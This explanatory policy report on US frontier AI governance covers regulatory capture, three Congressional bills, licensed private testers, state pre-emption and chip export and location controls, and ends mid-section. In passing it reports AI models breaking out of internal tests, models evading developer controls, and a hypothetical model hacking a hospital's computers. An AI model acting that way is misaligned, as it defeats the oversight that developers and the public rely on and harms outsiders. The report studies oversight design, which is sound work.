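Incident reports are meant to go to the government. Michael is building a system that should give officials early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. He also wrote the memorandum defending the Pentagon's supply-chain label on Anthropic, so Anthropic, one of the six companies, will report its mistakes to an official who has already called it a security risk. It may report only what the rules require.

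Other communication between the companies and the force will run through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. A single channel is simpler for four officials who all have other jobs. But it could let the companies agree on a common position before the government hears from any of them, and a developer outside the group has no obvious way to take part.

The accord sets no clear penalties for breaches. In October the force's leaders warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but government agencies would have to punish companies using powers they already have. Commerce could send another export letter, and the Federal Trade Commission could accuse a company of deceiving consumers if it advertised safety checks that it never made. Officials would therefore decide when to enforce standards that the companies write. A company can't tell in advance which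 failure would bring which response, or whether officials would treat a rival the same way.

### Three mechanisms of capture

People use "regulatory capture" for several different processes, and a rule can suffer from one of them without the others.

Sometimes the leading companies write the rules. Governments have good reason to consult them because they know the technology best, but they can also recommend whatever they already do. Anthropic and OpenAI gave the government access to new models for testing before any law required it. A law requiring these tests would change little for them, while a newcomer would have to set up the whole process. The accord gives companies more influence still, since its signatories write the standards they will be checked against.

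Compliance has fixed costs that burden small developers more than large ones. Rules can therefore favour large companies without anyone intending it, and could drive small developers out of the market even if no one lobbied the regulator.

Dependence is harder to see from outside. A regulator without its own experts has to rely on the industry's explanations, tools and former employees. It may come to see problems as the industry does, or its officials may avoid offending companies that might hire them later. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models for the US government, is vulnerable to this dependence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described it in November as tiny, without a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research. Its staff were reporting to the White House, which makes the center politically as well as technically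 dependent.

A rule that looks strict can fail if the agency enforcing it lacks staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposal for compulsory federal tests before release. Under the proposal, the testers couldn't block a model, and the developer could release it if the testers missed their deadline. The institute concluded that the check would be only as strong as the testing agency's capacity. It also questioned the plan to build a new industry of private assessors, because a government team might be faster when there are roughly five frontier developers.

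A captured rule can still be better than no rule. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), distinguish weak capture from strong capture. In weak capture, industry influence makes the rule less useful, but the public is still better off with it. In strong capture, the public would be better off if the government abolished the rule or replaced it entirely. Evidence that companies influenced an AI law is therefore a good reason to amend it, but isn't enough to show that Congress should reject it.

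### A hypothetical: $20 million a year

Suppose a safety law costs every developer $20 million a year in tests, security and reports. That is 0.04% of annual revenue for a developer with $50 billion in revenue, but 40% for one with $50 million, which would probably have to close or give up frontier models.

A size threshold can change this. Anthropic's June framework would cover only companies that had used more than 10^25 operations to train a model and either earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development, according to Quartz (2026). The four imaginary companies below all meet the training condition.

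| Company (hypothetical) | AI revenue | AI research spending | $20 million as a share of revenue | Covered by the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | $50 billion | $20 billion | 0.04% | Yes |
| Growing developer | $600 million | $400 million | 3.3% | Yes |
| Small developer | $50 million | $40 million | 40% | No |
| Start-up with rich investors | $50 million | $1.2 billion | 40% | Yes |

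The small developer now pays nothing, so the strongest version of the complaint about costs no longer applies. The start-up with rich investors still pays $20 million. That is 40% of its revenue but only 1.7% of what it spends on research, and revenue alone is a poor measure of what a young AI company can afford.

The growing developer owes $20 million a year once its revenue passes $500 million. An extra $2 million in sales could therefore leave it $18 million worse off, so it may choose to stay small or sell itself to one of the leaders. A law could avoid this by phasing in the duties, for example by requiring only incident reports at first and full audits two years later.

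The example leaves out any compulsory wait before release, which is also harder on a new company with nothing else to sell.

A threshold also does not change who writes the rule, and it may make the regulator more dependent on industry. If a law covers only five companies, almost everyone with practical experience of complying with it works for one of them. The regulator hears regularly from those five and seldom from companies that the rule might later keep out. A threshold works better if the regulator has its own technical staff and must consult developers below it before changing the rules.

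### What happened with airlines and data protection

The Civil Aeronautics Board is probably the classic case of a licensing body that protected existing companies. From 1938 it decided which airlines could fly between American states, on which routes and at what fares. A Senate subcommittee's 1975 report, *Civil Aeronautics Board Practices and Procedures*, found that the board had granted none of the 79 applications it received between 1950 and 1974 from companies that wanted to enter the scheduled domestic airline industry.

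It is hard to believe that all 79 applicants were unfit. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas didn't need the board's permission, and several of them ran busy routes at much lower fares.

This is strong evidence that a licensing body can close a market for decades, but the board's job differed from an AI safety regulator's. The law required it to consider whether the public needed a new service and to look after the industry's economic health, so turning away competitors was close to what Congress had asked for. From 1958 a separate agency, now called the Federal Aviation Administration, handled safety. The board's record therefore counts most heavily against licences that depend on whether the market needs another company. A licence that depends only on whether a product is safe gives officials less of an excuse to reject competitors, though they can still be slow or unfair.

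The June order on model review already mixes two aims, protecting infrastructure and keeping the United States ahead in AI. An official with the second aim has a reason to go easy on the leading American companies, because weakening them might look like helping China. A safety regulator would be easier to trust if Congress gave that aim to another body.

In 1978, Congress passed a law ending the Civil Aeronautics Board's control over airline routes and fares, with the support of the board's own chairman, the economist Alfred Kahn. The board closed a few years later. So even a badly captured system can be undone, but this one lasted 40 years, and AI companies could settle a great deal in four years.

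In the study of Europe's data protection law, concentration rose without any licensing. Websites chose to drop smaller vendors, perhaps because they felt legally safer with a well-known one. The accord could have a similar effect. A bank that wants to avoid blame may decide to buy AI only from companies with an outside auditor, and a small developer without one would then lose the sale even though no rule excluded it.

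Outside advertising, the increase soon faded, so this evidence doesn't show that safety rules permanently favour large companies. It also comes from a market where websites can switch vendors in an afternoon. Customers who have built their products around one AI model may switch more slowly, so the effect could last longer.

### The charge against the November plan

Sacks has a point about who drafted the plan. The head of one leading company wrote it, and the heads of its main competitors had backed the call that preceded it. Some of the plan's requirements, such as risk assessments and outside tests, resemble what those companies already do, so rivals outside this group would have more to change.

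A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress gives another reason for suspicion. Safety advocates said it was weaker than the main bill already there, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill* (October 2026). A company can sincerely want regulation and still prefer a mild version.

But companies may also have an honest reason to ask for a rule that binds them. A company may think the whole industry is moving too fast but expect to lose customers and staff if it slows down alone. A law solves that problem by making its competitors slow down too.

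The parts of the plan that would burden the leading companies most are hard to explain as regulatory capture. Evaluators inside a company would see things it might prefer to hide. A government that could block a training run could destroy a year's work, and Anthropic had just learned how the government might use that kind of power. The waiting period would fall first on whichever company was ahead. Epoch AI put the lead of closed models over open ones at six to seven months in cybersecurity, so a 90-day wait could use up almost half of that lead if foreign developers didn't also wait.

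Among American companies, the wait would do less to help those behind, because each would have to stop when it reached the same point. It might preserve the existing order while slowing everyone down. That would benefit the leaders, but they would sacrifice a fair amount of their own speed to get it.

The two approaches look quite different when set against the five decisions:

| Decision | September accord | Amodei's November plan |
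|---|---|---|
| Who may train | The company | The company, unless the government blocks a risky run |
| Who holds the weights | The company | The company |
| Who may release | The company | The company, after compulsory risk assessment and outside tests |
| Who gets access | Customers the company chooses | Customers the company chooses; evaluators work inside the company |
| Who can overrule | Nobody, under the accord itself | The government, for risky training |

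The November plan would move power from companies to the government. Whether that disperses power depends on details such as appeals, published reasons and the regulator's independence. Sacks's objection would be much stronger if the White House could use the new power as it used the export letter in June, and weaker if an independent agency had to persuade a court.

The accord shifts almost no power, which is why critics on the left worry more about voluntary rules than about strict ones. Hanley and Rao distrust the antitrust exemption for a similar reason, because it would free companies from an existing law in return for cooperation they could abandon. A small competitor or a safety group can comment on a draft of a binding law, sue over the final version or ask Congress to change it, but under the accord the companies set the standard and pick the auditor, and outsiders can do little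 except complain.

Sacks's allies could answer that a voluntary pact, unlike a law, can't keep anyone out of the market. That is true of formal exclusion, and it makes the accord less dangerous than the Civil Aeronautics Board. An audit that a company arranges for itself may also find something useful. In Carpenter and Moss's terms, the accord is probably weak capture as long as it doesn't take the place of a law.

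It could do so in two ways. Members of Congress might decide that the companies are handling the problem and drop their own bills. Or the government might turn the accord itself into law. Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering this when the companies signed. The companies' internal standards would then be the obvious first draft, and six of the largest companies in the industry would have written the rules for everyone else. Those standards are due on 31 January and the SI Force's 120 days run out on 12 February, so other developers and the public have less than two weeks to object to them.

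## Three bills in Congress: a federal regulator and private verifiers

By early December 2026, members of Congress had drafted three bills that could replace the voluntary accord and the White House's unpublished rules: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a comparison in the newsletter Transformer.

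The bills differ on who should test the models and whether developers need approval to release them. MONITOR would require approval before release, much like the licences that researchers proposed in 2023, while FRONTIER would mostly let developers release models without it. Both would rely on independent verification organisations, private bodies that the government approves to test AI developers. SAFE would instead put government testers inside the companies.

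### Where the bills stand

FRONTIER is the oldest of the three bills. Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, started with a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages in June. In July they introduced a shorter bill, H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version and said the full text would follow, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Obernolte hasn't formally joined the revised bill, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

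Also on 19 November, House Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and House Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of SAFE. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the outline as a basis for further comment. By early December, SAFE had become a discussion draft, which nobody has yet introduced as a bill. Senator Schiff announced the introduction of MONITOR on 3 December, in another release carried by Targeted News Service.

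The current Congress ends in early January. Any bill that hasn't passed by then has to start again in the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

The table also includes Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, because it would restrain the regulator much more than the three bills would.

| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | July version introduced; summary of revision published | Introduced 3 December | Discussion draft | Leaked draft, under revision |
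| Developers covered | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for bigger companies* | Developers of advanced models; threshold — | Frontier developers; threshold — | Frontier developers; threshold — |
| Who tests | Licensed private bodies | Private verification bodies | Government evaluators inside the company | Private evaluators who certify themselves |
| Who can block a model | Commerce Secretary* | The Commerce regulator, by withholding approval | Commerce Secretary | A federal court, if Commerce asks |
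| On what standard | Imminent catastrophic risk* | — | Government safety standards; "serious and immediate danger" for emergency orders | Imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Deadline for review | None, because release doesn't wait for a review* | — | — | — |
| Appeal | — | — | Sponsors promise "due process"; details — | The court decides before any block |
| State laws | Stronger ones survive | Stronger ones survive | Stronger ones survive | Most laws on frontier AI fall; child-safety laws survive |

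An asterisk marks a provision from the July version of FRONTIER that the revision may have changed. A dash marks a point that Transformer's coverage of the proposals does not settle.

Deadlines and appeals will largely determine how much power the regulator gets. Under MONITOR, for example, much depends on whether a model counts as approved if officials don't answer in time. If a law doesn't mention appeals, a company could normally still sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets federal courts set aside arbitrary decisions and order an agency to act when it has unreasonably delayed a decision. But courts are often patient with an overworked agency, so a lawsuit is a poor substitute for a deadline.

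### Who would have to do what under FRONTIER

The July text, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), sorts developers by size. Any developer above the training threshold must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about a critical safety incident within 72 hours. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) explains that the threshold counts later modifications as well as the original training run, so a developer can't avoid it by dividing the work into stages.

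A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It must publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it has followed it. Only "very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, need a licensed body to judge whether the framework is good enough. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that the annual audit checks compliance with the framework rather than its adequacy. A large developer with a weak framework could therefore pass its audit every year.

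The regulator may raise these thresholds but not lower them. That protects small companies from a regulator that gradually extends its reach, which was one of the worries about licensing in 2023. But if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computation, the regulator could not cover those models without a new law from Congress.

### How quickly could the government stop a model?

Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to go to federal court to block a model, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). It would have to persuade the court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's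 controls.

The court would decide "without deference" to Commerce or the outside evaluators, as Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. It would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode notes that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale.

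Anthropic had reasons to want a strict test after the June export letter and the Pentagon's labels. Hashim calls the draft the work of "a company that has been targeted by a capricious executive branch". Requiring Commerce to prove the danger to a judge might well have prevented or shortened the June shutdown, unless Commerce had better evidence than outsiders know about.

But going to court takes time. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have up to 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell Commerce, whose lawyers would then have to prepare their own detailed case. In the dispute over the Pentagon's labels, Judge Lin issued her first order 27 days after Hegseth announced the decision. At that pace, a model capable of serious attacks could stay on sale for about a month. A late order would still help with a model that runs on its developer's servers, but it couldn't recall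 weights that had already been published.

The word "imminent" would also be a problem. A model that helped someone work towards a biological weapon over two years might be extremely dangerous without posing a risk that a judge would call imminent.

The three bills prioritise speed. The July version of FRONTIER would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development or deployment over an imminent catastrophic risk. SAFE would give the Secretary a similar emergency power almost immediately, while most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. So for about a year and a half, the Secretary could halt models without the standards and inspectors that should inform such a decision. That may be better than leaving the public unprotected, but it depends heavily on the judgement of one official whom the president can fire.

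Congress could let the Secretary suspend a model at once, but have the suspension lapse after a fixed time unless a court extended it. Federal judges already issue temporary restraining orders, which normally expire after 14 days. Under a similar limit, Commerce could still have ordered Anthropic on 12 June to suspend access, but to keep the suspension in place after 26 June, it would have had to show a judge its evidence. The judge could have examined classified material in private.

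Amodei's November plan, which came after the leak, seems to allow the government more power than the draft did, but it leaves open whether officials would have to go to court first.

### One model under two laws

Larkfield, the imaginary developer from earlier examples, wants to build a model called Heron that could do much of its research staff's work. The table shows who would decide at each step once MONITOR or SAFE was fully in force.

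| Step | Under MONITOR | Under SAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Train Heron | Larkfield | Larkfield, within any limits that CAISI sets on how fast capabilities may grow |
| Hold the weights | Larkfield | Larkfield |
| Use Heron inside the company | Probably Larkfield, since the approval is for release | Larkfield, but only after government evaluators test Heron |
| Test Heron before release | An independent verification organisation | Government evaluators working inside Larkfield |
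| Allow the release | The Commerce regulator | Larkfield, if Heron meets government standards and the Commerce Secretary doesn't block it |
| Choose the customers | Larkfield, unless the approval comes with conditions | Larkfield, unless the government standards restrict access |
| Make Larkfield pay if Heron harms an outsider | A court, under existing law | A court, under a new liability rule |

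MONITOR gives testing and release decisions to different people. If a private body found Heron safe and the regulator still refused it, Larkfield could show a court the test results. The regulator would have great power over the release, but it wouldn't control all the evidence. Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR would in effect formalise the administration's current approach, which Conner calls de facto licensing. A statute would at least give the regulator a clear legal basis and could require it to publish its criteria.

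Under SAFE, the people who set Heron's limits and the Secretary who could block it would both work in the Commerce Department. CAISI is part of that department, so a Secretary who wanted to punish Larkfield might also pressure the testers. But government testers don't depend on fees from Larkfield. They would also see Heron before Larkfield's staff used it, which matters because OpenAI's models broke out of internal tests in 2026 without any public release.

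SAFE would also give the government a say over training. CAISI could require developers to accept "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would, in effect, let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, which is the work Larkfield wants Heron to do. That is a large power for such a thinly staffed office. CAISI would have 18 months to recruit before most measures take effect, but the models would keep improving in the meantime.

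The liability rule would disperse some of this power. It would make Larkfield liable if Heron took an unintended action that harmed someone outside the company, for example by breaking into a hospital's computers. The hospital could sue without waiting for Commerce to act. But a lawsuit comes after the damage, and a developer can't fully compensate people for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

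### How a government licenses private testers

The July text of FRONTIER sets out a private testing system in some detail:

1. The government defines the outcome. A developer must reduce catastrophic risk until a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk that remains.
2. Private bodies apply to become independent verification organisations. Each submits a plan for testing developers, correcting weaknesses and keeping its methods up to date.
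3. An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security licenses a body after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that its plan is adequate. The government can license several.
4. Each very large developer chooses one of them. It must give the body access to the records, staff and systems it needs, and the assessment covers models that only employees use.
5. The body reports to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. It lists any weaknesses and recommends corrections.
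6. The Under Secretary withdraws the licence if the body loses its independence, departs seriously from its plan or relies on obsolete methods.

A body also loses its licence if models it verified turn out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This gives verifiers a good reason to report problems, but it may also encourage them to list every weakness they can think of, which would make the serious ones harder to notice.

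The outcome itself leaves a lot of room for judgement. Suppose a model is expected to bring $100 billion in benefits but might cause a catastrophe costing $5 trillion. A tester who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% calculates an expected loss of $50 billion and passes the model, while one who puts it at 3% calculates a loss of $150 billion and fails it. Nobody can yet measure such a risk precisely enough to say which tester is right, so the developer's choice of tester could decide the result.

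The text also excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. The testers would therefore assess what companies and their customers might do with a model, but would mostly ignore the risks of lawful government use. This is a serious omission for anyone worried about power passing to the state.

### Ball's case for private governance

Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate large developers instead of individual models, prefers several private bodies to one central regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary system in which private bodies authorised by the government would certify developers that met a heightened standard of care. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing its models.

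Ball thinks ordinary regulation would adapt too slowly to changes in AI, and estimates that a given capability becomes about ten times cheaper within roughly a year. If a regulator took three years to write a rule, the capability could cost a thousandth as much by the time the rule took effect, and many more people would have it.

Ball also doubts that anyone knows the best way to govern frontier AI. Several bodies could try different technical standards and ways of checking compliance, and compete on cost. If one chose a bad test, developers could use a different body, whereas a central regulator would impose its mistake on everyone. A private body could also pass safety information between companies that antitrust law might stop from sharing it directly.

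Ball also argues that with a single regulator, a company or a president has only one office to influence. Several bodies would be harder to control if they were independent of one another and of the government office that authorised them.

Because the system is voluntary, a developer that distrusted all the private regulators could stay out and face lawsuits without the system's legal protection. This limits the regulators' power, but it also lets a reckless developer avoid them. The protection is probably worth most to a company with a lot to lose, so a small developer with few assets might not join.

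Ball's protection would make it harder for some victims to recover their losses. Someone defrauded with the help of a certified model could still sue the fraudster, but might lose the chance to sue the developer, which has far more money. SAFE, by contrast, would expand liability. The two ideas could be compatible, because Ball's protection covers misuse by customers, while SAFE's rule covers actions by a model that nobody intended.

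FRONTIER adopts the idea of several competing bodies but requires the largest developers to be assessed. One endorser of the July bill called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes" in a release collected by Capitol Releases.

### Shopping for a lenient tester

Competition may not produce better tests, because the developer is the customer and may prefer a tester that finds little and causes no delay. Anthropic's draft makes this problem worse because it doesn't require evaluators to have a licence. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by Hashim, expects them to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

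Testers would have few customers. If five very large developers shared three testers, a tester with two clients might lose half its income by upsetting one of them. Even without taking a bribe, it might interpret doubtful results in the client's favour, or hire staff who found the client's explanations convincing.

Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* compares AI auditors to financial accounting firms. That comparison should worry people as well as reassure them, because the accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the energy company Enron's accounts for years while also selling it consulting services. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress created a board to inspect auditors and barred them from selling many other services to the companies they audited.

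FRONTIER's July text contains some protection of this kind. Licensed bodies must disclose their funding sources, and they can't keep their licences if they lose their independence. For the annual audits of large developers, the developer and the auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. Anthropic's draft also bans payment that depends on results. But neither ban stops a developer from replacing a strict tester when the contract ends.

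Assigning testers to developers would address that more directly, as the Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors suggests. An AI regulator could collect a fee from every developer and pick licensed testers at random, excluding any with a conflict of interest. It could also have a second tester repeat some of the work.

Assigning testers to developers would weaken the competition that Ball wants, because developers could no longer reward a better or cheaper method by choosing it. The regulator could preserve some variety by licensing testers with different approaches and rotating developers among them. Assigning testers at random would be safer than letting an official choose, because an official could send the strictest tester to a company that the administration disliked.

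Another possible remedy is to make testers liable. People harmed by a carelessly certified model could then sue the tester as well as the developer, and insurers would have a reason to examine a tester's methods before covering it. But few testing firms could pay for a disaster that killed thousands of people, and if the liability were too heavy, it might keep every competent firm out of the business.

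Public findings would let outsiders compare auditors. Under the July text, a large developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of its annual audit within 30 days. Researchers could then notice that one auditor never found anything, or that a company changed auditors right after a critical report. But redactions can hide a lot, since developers may remove trade secrets as well as dangerous information. They must justify each redaction and give the government a complete copy, which helps the regulator more than the public.

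Employees may know about problems that a tester never sees. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticised the July bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations of the new system. A protected way to report to the regulator or a state attorney general would give officials information that didn't come through the developer's chosen tester.

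### One office behind the testers

Licensing several private testers wouldn't disperse much power if one official could decide which of them operate. Under the July text, the Commerce Secretary appoints the Under Secretary who licenses the testers, writes the minimum requirements for their assessments and can put them out of business by withdrawing their licences. A tester that wants to keep its licence may report what it thinks the Under Secretary wants to hear.

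An administration could also weaken the system by not licensing any testers. Very large developers don't have to hire a tester until a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with capacity to take clients, so if the office never found a suitable applicant, the duty would never begin. Public safety would therefore depend on an official's willingness to license private testers, as well as on the testers' skill.

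The July text puts some limits on the office, which must propose regulations publicly and consider comments before adopting them. It must also make specific findings before it grants or revokes a licence, and expert panels can advise it. A body that lost its licence after a critical report could point to those findings in court. These protections are weaker if the office is free to license only its favourites.

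Congress could divide the work further. A multi-member commission with staggered terms could license the testers, while the Commerce Secretary kept only the emergency power. An inspector outside Commerce could repeat a sample of tests. Requiring at least three active licences would also help, although three firms trained in the same methods and reliant on the same office wouldn't be very independent.

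Anthropic's draft avoids creating a powerful licensing office by not licensing evaluators. Commerce could not set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. This restrains the government, but nobody could remove a bad evaluator, and stronger rules would require another act of Congress. Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions than FRONTIER's on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

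### Should states keep their own rules?

The bargaining over federal AI legislation at first centered on pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept it before persuading Trahan, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities had motivated her to support the bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that their June draft would have pre-empted state laws on AI development for three years.

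The July version of FRONTIER narrowed the override to three specific functions, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*. In September, Senate negotiators were still considering a bill that would have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. By December, all three main bills left stronger state laws in place. Jacobs described SAFE as a minimum standard that states could exceed.

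California, New York and Illinois have already enacted laws on frontier developers' transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). If those laws survive, a state can still respond when a federal regulator ignores a dangerous model. It can enforce its own law or pass a stronger one without waiting for Congress.

This second layer protects the public better than it protects developers. A state can help make up for a lax federal regulator by adding restrictions, but it can't give Larkfield permission that Commerce has refused. State laws therefore offer developers almost no protection against a vindictive federal regulator, so developers have to rely on the courts for it.

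FRONTIER's July text also gave states a part in federal enforcement. State attorneys general could ask for developers' incident reports and sue for penalties of up to $1 million for each day of a violation. But if the US attorney general sued over the same violation, the state's case would stop while the federal one continued. That spares a company from fighting the same case twice. It might also let an administration friendly to the company bring a weak case, settle for a small penalty and keep the state out.

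Supporters of pre-emption worry that companies will face different rules in every state. In a release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Scott Peters, a Democratic member of Congress, praised the July bill for setting uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork". American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* reports a similar argument for the June draft, that consistent national standards would support innovation.

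Small differences in wording can cause trouble. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the state laws required a catastrophe to arise from a single incident, but the June draft didn't. If a model helped with two linked attacks that each killed 30 people, the 60 deaths might have counted together under the federal draft but not under the state laws, so lawyers would have had to assess the same events twice.

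The July text adopted the single-incident wording, which removed this difference without pre-emption. Most remaining differences would probably make compliance more expensive, not impossible. A developer that must report to one authority within 72 hours and another within 24 can report to both within 24. If a developer can't obey both state and federal law, federal law normally prevails anyway.

A single federal rule would not guarantee clarity either. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, but the Institute for Security and Technology points out that four years later the government still had not settled on a definition of an incident serious enough to report.

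The objection is stronger when a state demands changes to the model itself. A developer can't easily build a separate model for each state, so the strictest large state could set the rule for the whole country, and people elsewhere can't vote its legislators out. Anthropic's draft would prevent this by stopping state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. After criticism, the company said its pre-emption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. More narrowly, Congress could require states to use federal definitions and reporting forms but let them impose stricter duties.

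## Controls built into AI chips, and who would hold the keys

The bills in Congress rely on people to file reports, run tests and obey orders. A government could also act through the chips that AI runs on. Most of the measures described so far let developers train whatever they can afford. But training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, so whoever controls the chips also has a say over training. By December 2026 Congress was close to requiring checks on where exported AI chips end up. Researchers have also designed chips that would stop working without regular permission from a regulator.

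### Why regulators are interested in chips

AI chips are physical objects that an inspector can count, unlike model weights, which are files that anyone can copy. They are also expensive and very hard to make. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) points out that only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that etch them, that TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the vast majority, and that just a few companies, including Nvidia, AMD and Google, design the hardware. A government that wants every new AI chip to have a certain feature therefore has to deal with only a handful of firms.

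A fairly small number of companies also own most of the chips and keep them in large data centres. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a census could therefore find nearly all the chips. The census would probably exempt gaming chips. The best gaming chips aren't dramatically weaker than data-centre chips for AI work, but a company that bought enough of them to train a frontier model would be hard to miss.

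For the same reasons, chip controls are hard to escape. A developer that can't get permission for a model in one country might move to another, but the data centres there would mostly use chips from the same few firms.

### Four kinds of control

Export limits restrict who may buy chips. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (November 2026) also covers foreigners who rent them. It restricts exports to overseas data centres that supply a lot of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. It also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. US companies can avoid this licence requirement by reporting to the government, which gives an American cloud company in Malaysia an advantage over a Malaysian one. The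 Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

Location checks test whether a chip has stayed where its buyer promised to keep it. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Light takes about a millisecond to travel 200 kilometres through optical fibre, so a chip that replies over fibre within a millisecond can't be more than about 100 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but can't speed it up. The check fails if someone copies the chip's secret identity key to a machine that stays behind at the approved site.

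Reporting rules require developers to tell a government about large training runs. Chips could help prove that the reports are true. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that issue signed receipts for the work they do. Software would add up the receipts and show the government that a model had used less computation than permitted, without revealing the exact amount or how the developer trained the model.

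Operating licences are the most restrictive of these controls, because the chip itself blocks unapproved work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares them to temporary passwords that unlock a set amount of computing.

| Control | What the government learns | Can it stop a chip already in use? |
|---|---|---|
| Export limit | Who is buying, and for what | No |
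| Location check | Roughly where the chip is | Not by itself |
| Training report | How much computation a model used | Not by itself |
| Operating licence | Which chips need permission, and perhaps why | Yes |

A location check can become an off-switch if the chip must also stop working when it can't confirm its location. Whoever runs the trusted servers used for the check could then disable a chip by not responding to it.

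### What Congress was about to pass

In early December, three chip bills were part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. The next day, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that Congress was on track to pass the defence bill within days.

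*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes two bills. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, giving legislators a say in decisions the Commerce Department now makes. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment and give allied countries 150 days to align their controls.

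The Chip Security Act targets chip smuggling. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026), it passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. Under the committee's version, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to require, within a year of the act becoming law, that exported AI chips have a way to detect diversion. Commerce could choose among methods such as inspections and timed signals. Companies would have to tell Commerce if a check failed or they found signs of tampering.

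Rehman, who has no legal background, noticed that the inspections need only be "periodic". Unless they are also a surprise, a smuggler can move the evidence before inspectors arrive. The original bill of May 2025 would have required the first security measures within 180 days.

The Chip Security Act would shift fairly little power. The Commerce Department would learn more about where chips go, but it couldn't switch them off. An advocacy page for the bill, *The Chip Security Act*, claims that it prohibits kill switches, but the wording the page quotes says only that nobody may read the act as requiring one. A manufacturer could still add a kill switch voluntarily, and a later law could require it.

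Nvidia has begun tracking chips without waiting for Congress. According to Faisal, the company announced on 30 November that specialist cloud companies outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits.

People can also report smuggling. In May the Senate unanimously passed a bill to reward whistleblowers who report illegal exports (Office of Senator Warner, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). Rewards spread enforcement among many people without giving anyone control over a chip.

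### From inspections to a chip that checks for permission

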